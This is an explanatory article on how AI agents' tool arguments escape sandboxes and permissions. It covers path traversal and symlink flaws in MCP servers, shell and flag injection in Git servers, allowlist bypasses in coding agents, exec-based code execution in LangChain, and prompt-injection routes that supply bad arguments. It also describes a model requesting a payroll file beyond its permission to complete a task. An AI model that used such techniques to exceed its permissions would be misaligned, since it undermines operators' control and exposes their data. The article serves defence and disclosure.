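# Escaping an AI agent's sandbox and permissions through tool arguments

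## What a tool argument is, and how attacking one differs from jailbreaking a model

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model take actions as well as answer questions. The model only produces text. To read a file, query a database or send a message, it writes a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and gives values for the tool's arguments, such as a file path, a shell command or a few lines of Python. Ordinary software then carries out the call. A tool-argument attack succeeds when one of those values makes the tool exceed its intended limits, for instance by opening a file the agent was not meant to read. This can happen without the model breaking any of its own rules, and the call may look much like the others in the log.

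Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. According to the US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), it has become the de facto standard for connecting AI-driven services. A program that offers tools through MCP is called an MCP server. The MCP project released the current version of the specification on 28 July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

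### From a request to an effect

Take a tool called `read_note`, which reads text files under `/work/notes`, and a user who asks an agent what Monday's meeting decided. Before the model can choose a tool, the agent framework (the software between the model and its tools) has to find out which tools exist. It asks the MCP server for a list. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that governs this exchange, each entry carries a name, a description in natural language and a schema, which is the formal list of the tool's arguments and their types. Stripped of its punctuation, the entry for `read_note` would hold this:

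```
name:         read_note
description:  Reads a text file under /work/notes
arguments:    path (string, required)
```

The framework places the entry in the model's input along with the user's question. The entry includes a description of what the tool is for and a schema that defines the form a call must take. The model then writes a call such as `read_note(path="/work/notes/monday.txt")`.

*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language model never calls a tool directly. An interpreter, an ordinary deterministic program, reads the model's output, makes the call, and runs the model again with the result added to its input. Some frameworks expect the call as JSON, a plain text format for structured data, and others as a small program in Python or JavaScript.

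Between parsing the call and running it, the framework may submit it to a call check, a program or person that permits or refuses it. The MCP specification recommends such a check but does not require one. Client programs "should" show the user a tool's inputs and "should" ask for confirmation of sensitive operations, and in technical standards "should" allows exceptions, unlike "must". Unless a check refuses the call, the framework then runs the executor, the code that carries out the call. In the simplest version of `read_note`, the executor is a single line that opens whatever file `path` names and returns the contents. The model reads the contents and either answers the user or writes another call.

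*ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026), a study of how tools handle the arguments they receive, represents a tool call as a tool *T* and a set of pairs, *a*₁ = *v*₁ to *aₙ* = *vₙ*, where each *a* is an argument and each *v* is the value the model chose for it. The schema specifies the type of every *v*, but it doesn't show who influenced the choice of *v* or what *v* will do once the executor uses it.

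### Why a valid call need not be a safe one

Suppose the model writes `read_note(path="/work/payroll/salaries.csv")` instead. The schema requires only a string, so the framework accepts the call and dispatches it. The one-line executor then opens the payroll file if the operating system allows it. The restriction to `/work/notes` appears only in the description, which guides the model's choice but does not constrain the executor. Checking that the path starts with `/work/notes` would not be enough either, because `..` segments and filesystem links can lead from a permitted directory to a forbidden one.

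A stricter schema can block some dangerous arguments. MCP tools declare their arguments in JSON Schema, which can restrict a string to a pattern or a fixed list of values. A proposal from Model Context Protocol would let tools state more complex conditions, such as requiring either an ID or a name. A fixed list is a good defence when the safe values are few and known in advance. It isn't an option for most paths and commands, because the schema describes only the argument's text, while the danger depends on the state of the file system at that moment or on how a shell divides a line into commands. Ananto and colleagues also point out that two string arguments can need different security checks, as when one holds a database query and the other a web address.

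The problem extends beyond files, as the specification's shopping basket example shows. One tool creates a basket and returns an identifier, and the model supplies that identifier as an argument when it adds an item. Since the current version of MCP keeps no session between requests, a server that needs to keep state has to rely on such identifiers. A well-formed identifier can still belong to another customer's basket. The specification therefore advises servers that can identify the caller to check on every call that the caller is authorized to use the identifier.

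It also separates two kinds of error, along roughly the same line. A malformed request, or one for a tool that does not exist, produces a protocol error. A flight search with a departure date in the past produces an error from the tool itself, because only the tool's code contains the rule that the date must be in the future. The client should pass tool errors back to the model so that it can correct the argument and try again. This helps with honest mistakes, but it also means that a refused argument may soon return in a different form, so the executor's check has to hold against repeated attempts.

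Under MCP, servers "must" validate every tool input, but the protocol standardises messages and cannot inspect what a server does with them. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) observes that real deployments implicitly leave the agent to construct safe arguments, even where the server has direct access to local files and processes. In May 2026, the NSA described MCP's security as "highly dependent on implementation discipline" and advised developers to validate arguments against expected ranges and the context of use as well as the schema. The July version of the specification, released after that guidance, still leaves the checking to each server.

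Ananto and colleagues tested 273 open-source MCP servers by fuzzing, which means running a program on large numbers of generated inputs. They kept every input valid under the tool's schema and confirmed bugs on 118 of the servers. That 43% is not an estimate for MCP servers in general, because the team tested only the servers from a much larger catalogue that it could build and run without missing credentials or backends. Of the 253 distinct bugs, 64 let a path leave its permitted directory and three let an argument run operating-system commands. Most were less dramatic, with tools copying unfiltered text into their output or logs. The 64 path flaws still suggest that many developers have treated a schema-valid argument as a safe one.

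### Jailbreak, prompt injection and tool-argument attack

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something it was trained or instructed to refuse. In its taxonomy of attacks on AI, the US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies jailbreaking as a direct prompting attack, meaning that the attacker is the system's user. The classic example is a user who persuades a chatbot to give dangerous instructions.

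In prompt injection, a model reads material containing hidden instructions and follows them as if they came from its user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text asking for approval. The recruiter's system reads the CV as data, but the model follows the hidden text as an order, even though the applicant never had access to the system.

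Writers disagree about what "prompt injection" covers. The software developer Willison (2024) complained that people use the term when they mean jailbreaking, and he had already objected that an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, classed jailbreaking as prompt injection. NIST also uses "direct prompt injection" for instructions that a user types to override the application designer's. The narrower sense, which covers only instructions that arrive in outside material, is more useful for agents because it separates what the user asked for from what a stranger planted.

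A tool-argument attack differs from both in its target.

| | Jailbreak | Prompt injection | Tool-argument attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker targets | The model's refusals | The model's handling of outside material | The software that receives the argument |
| What counts as success | The model produces forbidden content | The model follows a planted instruction | The tool reads, changes or contacts something beyond its intended limits |
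| Where the evidence lies | In the model's output | In the material read, and in the departure from the user's request | In the effect on files, processes or the network |
| Who can repair it | The model's developer, in part | The model's developer and the application's designer, in part | The tool's developer, usually with a change to the code |

A tester can judge a jailbreak from the transcript alone, but not a tool-argument attack, because a file tool that opens the wrong file usually returns without a crash or a warning. To catch such cases, Ananto and colleagues had to record which files a tool opened and check whether their resolved locations were inside the permitted directory.

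The difference in who can repair the fault comes from how the two kinds of software work. David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form reaches a database as a command. Developers can eliminate SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep data separate from instructions so that the database engine never runs data as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (the next fragment of text) from everything in its input, and David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is. Faults in an executor are preventable, as SQL injection is, because a file tool can check where a path leads before opening it, and the result does not depend on how persuasive any text is.

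In practice the two often occur together. In the running example, a supplier might send the user a document with a request for the payroll file buried in it. The user saves the document among the notes, and the model reads it, treats the request as part of its task and writes a call with the payroll path. Prompt injection has supplied the argument, and the one-line executor then discloses the file. This incident would not have happened if the model had ignored the request, but an executor restricted to `/work/notes` would have prevented both this incident and every other one that takes the same route, however the request was worded.

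Even after the executor is repaired, an injected instruction can make the agent misuse tools within their proper bounds, for example by reading a permitted note and sending it to the wrong person with a permitted mail tool. No argument in that sequence exceeds a tool's limits, unless the mail tool restricts its recipients. Some tools also have hardly any limits to exceed. Sun and colleagues exclude from their count of vulnerabilities any tool whose declared purpose is to run arbitrary shell commands. There is little to repair in such a tool's own code, so any restriction has to come from somewhere else.

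### Where a bad argument comes from

Security research most often studies tool arguments that originate in an attacker's text. That text may come from a user, a web page, a retrieved document or the output of another tool, and it does not always have to persuade the model of anything. Ananto and colleagues describe an attack in which the model only repeats attacker-supplied text written in the framework's own call format. The framework parses the repeated text and runs it as a call, because it cannot distinguish a call the model decided on from one it copied. They reproduced the behaviour on six agent frameworks, including LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI. Models do not normally refuse to repeat a passage, so the attack involves no jailbreak. They conclude that tools should treat arguments as untrusted when the call runs, since nothing in the call authenticates its source.

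A model's mistake can produce the same argument with no attacker present. The user may say "the March file" when two directories contain one, and the model may guess wrong. Adam and colleagues list both confusion and prompt injection as causes of incorrect arguments, whose results include deleted emails and overwritten configuration files. They also describe a case spanning two calls, in which a user asks an agent to set up a new project by copying a configuration file from an old one, and then asks it to publish the project on GitHub, a public code-hosting site. The copied file contains a private key, and the second call publishes it. They observed that Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku can do this, but the observation doesn't show how often it happens.

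The remaining origin is the model's own pursuit of its task. Suppose the user asks for the total cost of a project, and the notes list every item except wages. To give a complete answer, the model might request the payroll file, which contains the figure. It has not misread the path, and nobody has deceived it. The call serves the user's request but goes beyond what the user or the tool's developer allowed.

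Strictly speaking, only the first of these cases is an attack. The distinction matters for defences that act on the model, because a filter for planted instructions does nothing about a wrong guess, and clearer instructions from the user may do little about a document written to mislead. It matters much less for the executor, which receives the same string in each case. Adam and colleagues therefore treat the model as untrusted whether it is misbehaving or influenced by an injection, and NIST recommends designing applications around models as untrusted components. David C similarly suggests that designers consider the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to the agent's tools.

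### Leaving a sandbox and exceeding a permission

A sandbox is an environment meant to limit which files, programs and networks the code running inside it can reach. A permission is a rule about what an agent or tool may do with the things it can reach. An agent can exceed its permissions without leaving its sandbox, though people call both "escape". If the sandbox in the running example contains all of `/work`, then reading the payroll file breaks the limit on `read_note` even though the sandbox works as its builder intended.

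Sun and colleagues found a more serious instance in bytebot, an open-source agent that operates a desktop inside a Docker container, a common form of sandbox. One of its 16 tools writes a file to a path that the model supplies. The executor inserted that path, unchecked, into a shell command running with administrator (root) rights, so a crafted path could make the shell run another command. An attacker who influenced the path could take full control of the container. The tool's description gave no indication of this. The usual fix for this type of flaw is to write the file through a function that treats the path only as a name, and to remove administrator rights that the tool does not need.

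The demonstrated attack gave control inside the container. Reaching the host machine would have required a further weakness in the container or its configuration. The sandbox therefore helps, but only partly, because anything the operator has placed inside it (source code, passwords, a connection to the company network) is still exposed. Code can also escape a sandbox without the agent exceeding its permissions, as when an agent allowed to run any Python inside the sandbox runs code that reaches the host. In Adam and colleagues' example, publishing the key involved neither a sandbox escape nor a breach of permissions, since the agent was allowed both to copy the file and to publish the project.

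### Five places for a defence

Proposals for stopping bad arguments differ mainly in where they intervene in a tool call. A model's developer can train the model to ignore planted instructions and to write only arguments that respect a tool's stated limits. An organisation can scan tool descriptions for hidden instructions and misleading claims, before or after connecting an agent to the tools. A tool's developer can write the executor to treat every argument as untrusted input, which for `read_note` means resolving the path and refusing any file outside `/work/notes`. Before the executor runs, a call check can examine each call with its actual values or ask a person to approve it. The operating system can isolate the agent and its tools so that they cannot open the payroll file, even if a bad argument passes every other defence.

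## How file paths and shell commands exceed their limits

The same file path can lead to different places depending on the program's working directory and any links along the way, and the same shell command can have different effects depending on which program interprets it.

### How a path leaves its directory

The one-line version of `read_note` opens any path the model supplies. A first improvement is to have the model supply only the part after `/work/notes` and have the executor prepend that directory. For Monday's notes, the model writes `monday.txt` and the executor builds `/work/notes/monday.txt`.

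The join looks as if it confines the tool, but two dots in a path mean "the directory above". Suppose the model supplies a path with two dots in it:

```
base directory:      /work/notes
argument:            ../payroll/salaries.csv
joined path:         /work/notes/../payroll/salaries.csv
resolved location:   /work/payroll/salaries.csv
```

The operating system enters `/work` and then `notes`. The two dots take it back to `/work`, and from there it enters `payroll` and opens the salary file. This is path traversal, which Ananto and colleagues found repeatedly in MCP servers. The joined path begins with `/work/notes`, so a check for that prefix would approve it.

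An absolute path, which starts from the top of the file system, can have the same effect without any dots. Python's standard function for joining paths discards the base directory when the second part is absolute, and so does `path.resolve` in Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser. A developer who tests the tool only with ordinary file names will not see this happen.

A tool can check a path argument by working out its canonical path (the absolute location after relative steps and symbolic links are resolved) and comparing that with the permitted directory. This is sounder than refusing every argument that contains two dots. That filter blocks harmless paths such as `2026/../monday.txt`, which stays inside the notes directory, and misses absolute paths and links. Developers have made mistakes in both resolving the path and comparing it.

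### Comparing the beginnings of paths

Suppose the executor now resolves the two dots before testing whether the path begins with `/work/notes`. The test correctly rejects the payroll path, but it accepts a file in `/work/notes-private` because that path begins with the same characters. The test doesn't check for a slash after `notes`, which would mark the end of the directory's name.

Anthropic's Filesystem MCP server, one of the reference implementations for MCP, contained this error. The server lets programs such as Claude Desktop read, write and list files, and whoever sets it up names the directories it may use. Beber's *EscapeRoute*, published by the security company Cymulate, traced the flaw to a single "starts with" comparison. The server normalized the requested path before this comparison, so `..` alone would not have got past it. But a call could list, read or change files in any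 neighbouring directory whose name began with the name of a permitted one.

This exposed neighbouring directories whose names began with the allowed directory's name, but not unrelated directories elsewhere on the disk. Such names are common because people often copy a project and add "old" or "backup" to the end of its name.

The flaw is CVE-2025-53110. OSV's *GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w* (2025), an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities in open-source software, rates its severity at 7.3 out of 10. The entry lists the affected versions as all those up to 0.6.2 and those from 2025.1.14 until the fix in 2025.7.1. Beber reported the flaw on 30 March 2025, the day he found it, and Anthropic released the fix on 1 July.

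### Following a symbolic link

A symbolic link is a file-system entry that points to another file or directory. If `/work/notes/summary` in the permitted directory is a link to the salary file outside it, a program that opens the link gets the salary file. Checking the link's name therefore doesn't show which file the tool will read, even if the check compares whole directory names correctly.

The Filesystem server did check the target, and it still let such links through. Beber found the reason in the way the server handled its own errors. With the link above, the sequence would have run as follows:

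1. The server compared the requested path with the permitted directory. The link's name was inside, so the request passed.
2. The server asked the operating system for the canonical path. This lay outside the permitted directory, and the server raised an "access denied" error.
3. The same function had an error handler, written for a different situation. A new file has no canonical path before it exists, so for new files the handler checked the directory that would contain them.
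4. The handler did not distinguish a missing file from a refused one. It took the directory from the link's name, found that it was permitted, and approved the original path.

The server correctly refused the request, but the handler then allowed it. This flaw, CVE-2025-53109, let a call read or write any file that the server's account could access. Beber then showed that write access could lead to running code. He had the server write to a macOS folder whose files specify which programs start at login, and Calculator opened the next time the user logged in. He argues that an attacker could take over the whole machine in a similar way if the server ran with administrator rights.

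Besides a bad argument, the attack required someone to first put a link where the server would accept it. In Beber's demonstration, a local user with few rights created the link, and Claude, running for a user with more rights, followed it. Beber placed the link in a neighbouring directory and used the prefix flaw to reach it. OSV's *GHSA-q66q-fx2p-7w4m* (2025), the advisory for the link flaw, describes the problem as links within permitted directories, so the link flaw could be exploited without the prefix flaw. On a computer that isn't shared, a link could arrive in an unpacked archive or a copied code repository.

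During the tests, Claude looked up its list of permitted directories, noticed that it had used one not on the list, and said this might be a security vulnerability, but the server had already carried out the call.

The same fix repairs both flaws, but sources differ on the first safe release under the older numbering. The GitHub advisories list 0.6.3, while *CVE-2025-53109 Detail* (2025), the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists 0.6.4. Both sources list 2025.7.1 as a repaired version, so the discrepancy doesn't affect operators who install that version or a later one.

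### OpenClaw's patch tool

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people can run on their own computers. One of its tools, `apply_patch`, edits files according to a patch, a block of text that lists the files to change and the changes to make. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the tool takes the whole patch as a single required argument. The tool's schema therefore does not show that the argument contains file paths. The tool's own code has to find the paths in the text and check whether each one is allowed.

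*AI SAST Finding* (Kennedy, 2026), written for the security company Endor Labs, describes two branches in the code for that decision. If the operator had configured a sandbox directory, the tool checked that each path stayed inside it. Otherwise, the tool resolved the path to an absolute location and wrote or deleted the file there, without restricting where that location could be. This unchecked branch was the default whenever OpenClaw ran directly on a computer rather than in a Docker container.

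Endor Labs found the flaw with a program that reads source code and traces how data moves through it. It followed the patch text to the function that writes files and reported that only one of the two routes included a check. A test run in a container would have missed the flaw because the check worked there.

Kennedy writes that an attacker could use the flaw to add a login key for later access, replace OpenClaw's configuration with one that switches off authentication, schedule programs to run repeatedly, or delete files. The maintainers' advisory, in GCVE's *GHSA-R5FQ-947M-XM57* (2026), is more cautious, saying that the practical impact depends on the deployment and on who can trigger the agent's tools. The two accounts are compatible because the attack Kennedy describes needs a valid access token, and an owner who holds the only token gains little by attacking their own machine. The flaw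 matters much more if several people can send requests to one agent, or if the operator assumed that the agent could not write outside its workspace.

The vulnerability, CVE-2026-32060, affects versions up to 2026.2.13. Version 2026.2.14, released nine days after Endor Labs reported the problem, applies the workspace limit to the unsandboxed branch too. An operator can still turn the limit off for an agent that needs to write elsewhere.

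Within a month the project had published at least three more advisories about its workspace boundary. Each describes a different way for the check and the file operation to come apart:

- In some sandboxes the operator can mount extra directories, making them available inside. `apply_patch` did not apply the workspace check to those directories, although other file tools did. OSV's *GHSA-h9xm-j4qg-fvpg* (2026) gives 2026.2.23 as the repaired version and adds that default installations were not affected.
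- A link inside the workspace could point to an outside location where no file existed yet. The check passed, and the first write created the file there. GitLab's *GHSA-mgrq-9f93-wpp5* (2026) gives 2026.2.26 as the repaired version.
- Some checks interpreted a particular form of absolute path differently from the tools that later used it, so the boundary check examined one location and the tool opened another. GitLab's *GHSA-27cr-4p5m-74rj* (2026) calls this a "guard mismatch".

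The second of these resembles the error in Anthropic's server. The operating system cannot fully resolve a path to a file that does not exist yet, so developers write a special case for such files in their path checks. In both projects, the special case let a link through. The mounted-directory flaw, like the original `apply_patch` flaw, has a different cause. The program had a working check, but one way of accessing the disk did not use it.

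Accounts also conflict on whether `apply_patch` is enabled by default. Kennedy says it was in the versions he tested, the March advisory says it is experimental and disabled by default, and by July 2026 the documentation said it was enabled for every model. Operators would do better to check the setting in their installed version than to rely on any of these accounts.

### Commands as one string or as a list

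Many tools do their work by starting another program. Suppose the notes agent gets a second tool, `search_notes`, which runs an existing search program on `/work/notes` and takes the text to look for as its argument. The executor can start that program in two ways. If the user wants notes that mention a budget, they look like this:

```
one string for a shell:         search budget /work/notes
a list of separate arguments:   ["search", "budget", "/work/notes"]
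```

The first version goes to a shell, a program that reads lines of text as commands. The shell splits the line into words at the spaces, fills in variables and wildcards, and treats certain punctuation marks as instructions to end one command and start another, send output to a file, or insert the result of another command. Nothing in the line marks which part the developer wrote and which part came from the model. If the search text contains the right punctuation followed by the name of a program, the shell runs that program as well. This is called command injection, and it lets an attacker do anything the executor's account is allowed to do.

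The flaw that Sun and colleagues found in bytebot was of this kind, with a file path as the argument. Another was in a public Git-MCP-Server project by a developer named sigmade. Git is the program that most software developers use to record versions of their code. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4496* (2026), a record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, attributes the Git-MCP-Server flaw to a Node.js function that passes its text to a shell. Three tools for comparing versions of code used that function. The record rates the severity as low, partly because the attack must start from the local machine.

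The second version does not use a shell. The executor gives the operating system a program name and a list of strings, and the program receives each string whole. Spaces do not split the search text, and punctuation that a shell would interpret is just part of that text. This removes command injection, provided the program is not itself a shell.

| Search text from the model | One string for a shell | A list of separate arguments |
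|---|---|---|
| An ordinary word | The program searches for it | The program searches for it |
| Two words with a space | The shell splits them unless the developer quotes them | The program searches for the phrase |
| Punctuation that separates commands | The shell may run a second command | The program searches for the punctuation |
| A word that begins with a hyphen | The program may read it as an option | The program may read it as an option |

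The last row describes flag injection, which many security writers call argument injection. Command-line programs take their options, or flags, in the same list as their data, and by convention an item that begins with a hyphen is an option. The operating system passes on only the strings, without marking which ones the developer meant as data. The list keeps the search text separate from its neighbours, but the search program can still treat that text as an option if it begins with a hyphen. Quotation marks don't help, because a shell removes them before the program starts.

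An attacker's gains depend on the options the program offers. Many reading and searching programs can write their results to any file the user chooses, and some can start a helper program, for example to convert a document before searching it. These features are useful to a person at a keyboard, but in an agent's tool they can turn a harmless search into a way to overwrite files or run code. Developers can often close this gap with an argument separator, a marker after which the program treats every item as data.

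### The flaws in Anthropic's Git MCP server

Anthropic's Git MCP server, `mcp-server-git`, has had both path errors and flag injection. It gives agents tools for working with Git repositories, the folders in which Git keeps a project's files and their history. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp-Server-Git package* lists four flaws:

| Flaw | Cause | Consequence | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68143 | `git_init` created a repository at any path | The server's other tools could then work on that directory | Version 2025.9.25 removes the tool |
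| CVE-2025-68145 | The server did not compare the path in each call with the repository chosen at startup | Calls could reach other repositories | Version 2025.12.18 resolves both paths and compares them |
| CVE-2025-68144 | `git_diff` and `git_checkout` passed values to Git that it could read as options | A call could overwrite files | Version 2025.12.18 validates the values |
| CVE-2026-27735 | `git_add` accepted relative paths that led outside the repository | Outside files could enter the repository | Version 2026.1.14 leaves the check to Git's own program |

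The flag injection shows that an argument can be valid under its schema and still be dangerous. `git_diff` compares versions of a project, and one of its arguments names the version to compare with. The tool's code passed this value directly to Git. Git has an option that writes a comparison to a file, so an attacker could supply that option as the value and make Git overwrite a file of their choice. Cyata, the security company that discovered the 2025 flaws, explains in *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* that the comparison was usually empty. The attacker could therefore destroy the file's contents but had little control over what replaced them.

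According to NVD's *CVE-2025-68144 Detail* (2025), the repaired server rejects any value that begins with a hyphen and uses Git to check that the value refers to an existing version before running the command. The hyphen rule blocks one known kind of bad value. The Git check is stricter because it accepts only what the argument is supposed to contain. NVD lists the repaired release as 2025.12.17 and GitLab lists it as 2025.12.18, so requiring the later release is safer.

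The missing repository check was a simpler mistake. An operator could name a repository when starting the server, and would reasonably expect the tools to stay within it. Cyata found that the code ignored that setting when handling calls and used whatever path the model supplied. The model could therefore use `git_init` to turn almost any directory into a repository, then read its contents through the server's other tools. The text went into the model's input, so an attacker would have needed another tool to get it out.

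Cyata also ran code by combining the Git server with the Filesystem server or with a code editor that let the agent write files. A repository's configuration can name commands for Git to run when it processes a file. After `git_init` created a repository in a directory the agent could write to, the agent could add such a command to the configuration, and an ordinary Git operation would run it. The Filesystem server would not have to write outside its permitted directory. Checking each server's arguments separately could miss this attack, because one server wrote the dangerous configuration and the other later read it. Cyata advises operators to install the update and review which servers they run together.

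Ratings of these flaws vary. The Hacker News (2026), which reported Cyata's findings in January 2026, scores the `git_init` flaw at 8.8 out of 10 under version 3 of the standard severity scale, while OSV's *GHSA-5cgr-j3jf-jw3v* (2025) rates it as moderate. Anthropic classed Cyata's first report, in June 2025, as informative rather than a vulnerability, but reopened the case after a second report showed the flag injection and the code execution. It released the last repairs in December. On 18 December, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation of the argument injection flaw as "none" in the flaw's official record, MITRE's *mcp-server-git argument injection* (2025).

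The `git_add` flaw of 2026 arose because the tool, which selects files for the next saved version, used a Python library to change the repository's records directly. The library did not block paths outside the repository. `git_diff`, by contrast, had passed its value to the Git program with too little checking. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-27735* explains that the repair makes `git_add` use the Git program, which rejects outside paths itself. It also warns that files selected through the flaw could have left the machine when the agent later published its work. Replacing a command with a library call avoids the danger of passing unchecked values to the command, but may also remove a check that the command performed.

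Other developers have since made the same flag-injection mistake. VulnCheck's *git-mcp-server 2.15.1 Argument Injection via Git Ref Parameters* describes it in a separate project with a similar name. Three of the project's tools accepted values that began with a hyphen, so Git could write files outside the repository. The flaw affects versions up to 2.15.3. OSV's *CVE-2026-85626* (2026) lists the publication date as 4 September 2026, almost nine months after Anthropic fixed the same mistake.

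### Why approval by command name fails

The Git servers offer a fixed set of tools, but coding agents often let the model choose which command to run. Asking a person to approve every command would be slow, so developers usually keep an allowlist of commands that can run without approval, typically ones that list, read or search files.

Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents*, published in October 2025, describes how the security company got past such lists in three popular agents. ("RCE" is remote code execution, an attacker's ability to run code on someone else's machine.) In each agent, a single prompt ran a program of the testers' choice without asking for human approval. The attacks used command options rather than shell punctuation, which Trail of Bits says has no effect in most of the systems it audits because they already run commands without a shell.

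The first agent's broad allowlist let it run a project's automated tests without restriction. The test command has an option for choosing the program that runs the tests. The agent approved the command by name without checking this option, and the testers used it to start programs that were not on the list.

The developers of another agent had anticipated some of this. They kept a shorter list of permitted programs, filtered out well-known options that start other programs, and required a person's approval before the agent created a file. Trail of Bits found two permitted programs with unrestricted options, one that could write a file and another that could run it. The filter checked each command separately, and neither looked like creating and running a program.

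The remaining agent had a separate handler for each task instead of a list of shell commands for the model to use. Each handler took the model's value, validated it and built the command, a design Trail of Bits calls a facade. The search handler put the model's search text in the argument list without a separator before it, so the search program interpreted the text as an instruction. The program had an option for running another program on each result.

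In each agent, the developers had a narrower use in mind than the program they approved allowed. Approving a command by name approves every option the program has, including options added in later versions. Filtering out the dangerous options requires complete knowledge of each approved program. Trail of Bits points out that common utilities have hundreds of options between them, and that blocking all options would make the utilities useless. Public catalogues such as GTFOBins list hundreds of ordinary programs that can run code or alter files in unexpected ways, so an attacker does not have to find the gaps alone.

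Cyata's work on Git shows that an option filter is not enough, because Git also takes instructions from a repository's configuration. If an attacker can influence that configuration, a command with ordinary arguments may start another program. An approval rule would have to account for the files around the command, which differ in every project.

Outsiders cannot check the three cases because Trail of Bits did not name the products while it was still coordinating disclosure with their makers. Three agents are also too few to show how common the problem is. The typed prompts came from the testers, although the company reports that they also work when an attacker hides them in code comments or repositories. The cause is easier to verify, because public advisories for two separate Git servers describe the same error and give version numbers, and Trail of Bits cites earlier reports of command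 injection in Amazon Q, Claude Code and the code editor Cursor.

The company considers allowlists "fundamentally flawed" without a sandbox, though it does not reject them altogether. It ranks isolation first, handlers with argument separators second, and lists of command names last. Developers who keep a list should make it much shorter and compare it regularly with the public catalogues. A rule that permits one complete command with every argument fixed is safer than a rule that permits a command name, because the model cannot choose any of the values. It is also less useful to an agent whose searches and file names change with each request. Filtering options would achieve very little for an interpreter such as Python, because it is designed to run whatever code it receives.

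## Why Python code written by a model is hard to confine inside Python

Developers give agents a Python interpreter because a short program can handle many requests that a set of fixed tools cannot. Suppose a user asks the notes agent what an office move cost, and the figures are spread over forty notes. The model may get the total wrong if it adds the numbers by predicting text. If it writes a program instead, Python does the arithmetic, and the model only has to copy the numbers correctly.

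Hugging Face's *Secure code execution*, from the documentation for the open-source agent framework smolagents, gives further reasons to have a model write its actions as code. A program can pass one tool's result to another, keep an image in a variable and reuse a series of steps. Models have also seen a great deal of code in training. The framework's `CodeAgent` therefore writes its actions, including its tool calls, as Python.

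A tool that runs Python takes a program as its argument, and a program is much harder to check than a path. An executor can resolve a path and compare the result with the permitted directory, but a program can build a path while it runs or choose one based on what it has just read. Rice's theorem implies that no checker can correctly decide for every program whether it would ever open a forbidden file. A checker can refuse every program it cannot show to be harmless, but then it also refuses useful ones.

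### Running text with `exec` and `eval`

Python has two built-in functions that run text as code. `eval` computes a single expression, such as `1200 + 450`, and returns its value, while `exec` runs a whole program. `eval` is not much safer, because an expression can call functions, and a function can read a file or start another program. The simplest code tool passes the model's argument straight to one of the two:

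```
tool call:   run_python(code="print(1200 + 450 + 380)")
executor:    exec(code)
effect:      prints 2030
```

*Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) describes how web applications used this design. A user types a question, and the framework on the server inserts it into a prompt template. The model returns code, which the framework runs before sending the result to the user's browser. The user writes no code but can influence the code the model writes. *Generative AI Models* (2024), a report by the German cybersecurity agency BSI, gives the example of a website that solves maths problems. An attacker words a problem so that the model writes code to encrypt a connected database or return its contents.

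Python's `exec` runs model-written code inside the application's own process, with the application's privileges. The code can therefore read the application's variables, including any passwords stored in them, open every file the application's account can open, and connect to every machine the server can reach. A developer can choose which names the code starts with, but `exec` has no setting to limit which files or network addresses the code can use.

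An application may face a similar danger even if it offers no code tool. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026), which presents a dataset of 116 vulnerabilities in software built around language models, cites a remote code execution flaw in vLLM, a program for running models. The flaw was in the parser for tool calls from the model Qwen3-Coder.

### LangChain's early advisories

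The first well-known cases date from 2023 and concern LangChain, a framework for building applications on language models. The developers intended its LLMMathChain component only to answer arithmetic questions, but it ran the model's answer with `exec`, which accepts any Python. A user could therefore ask for other code and have the server run it. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-29374* (5 April 2023) lists versions up to 0.0.131 as affected and rates the severity at 9.8 out of 10.

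LangChain later replaced `exec` in this component with numexpr, a library for evaluating numerical expressions. The argument became a formula instead of a program, which is enough for arithmetic and leaves far less to check.

That repair would not have worked for PALChain, another LangChain component, because its purpose was to have the model write a Python program that solved a problem stated in words. According to Wiz's *CVE-2023-36258*, PALChain passed the program to `exec` without validating it. Wiz lists versions before 0.0.236 as affected, but CIRCL's *GHSA-2qmj-7962-cjq8* (2023) gives 0.0.247 as the fixed version. According to the software security company Safety, 0.0.247 is the version in which LangChain removed PALChain from its main package, having moved it to a separate one called `langchain-experimental`.

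PALChain remained unsafe after the move. Safety describes several attempts to repair it in the new package as incomplete and cites three more identifiers, CVE-2023-44467, CVE-2024-27444 and CVE-2024-38459. Anyone maintaining an application from that period should check whether it still imports PALChain from the experimental package, since updating only the main package would not remove it.

Liu and colleagues showed that the problem extended well beyond LangChain. Their program, LLMSmith, searched the source code of 11 frameworks for chains of calls leading from a public function to one that runs code. One chain began with a LangChain function for asking questions about a table and ended in `exec`. The team found 20 vulnerabilities, 19 of which allowed remote code execution, and the frameworks' developers confirmed 17 of the 20.

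They then tested 51 applications that looked vulnerable and successfully attacked 17, running code on 16 and injecting a database query into the other. Because the sample was chosen this way, the one-third success rate doesn't apply to applications in general. The other 34 may still be unsafe, since the attacks could have failed because of variation in the model's answers, prompt filters, isolated processes or blocked network connections.

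The study also explains that filtering users' questions offers little protection because many differently worded questions can lead a model to write the same code, and a filter would have to recognise them all. The code itself is a better place to look for danger, and several projects tried to restrict it.

### Why restrictions inside Python leave gaps

A developer can keep `exec` and try to remove the dangerous parts of Python before the code runs. The usual methods are to block imports of modules that handle files and processes, remove some built-in functions, and reject code that mentions a forbidden name. These controls run inside the same interpreter as the code they restrict, so code that gets around them can do anything the process can do.

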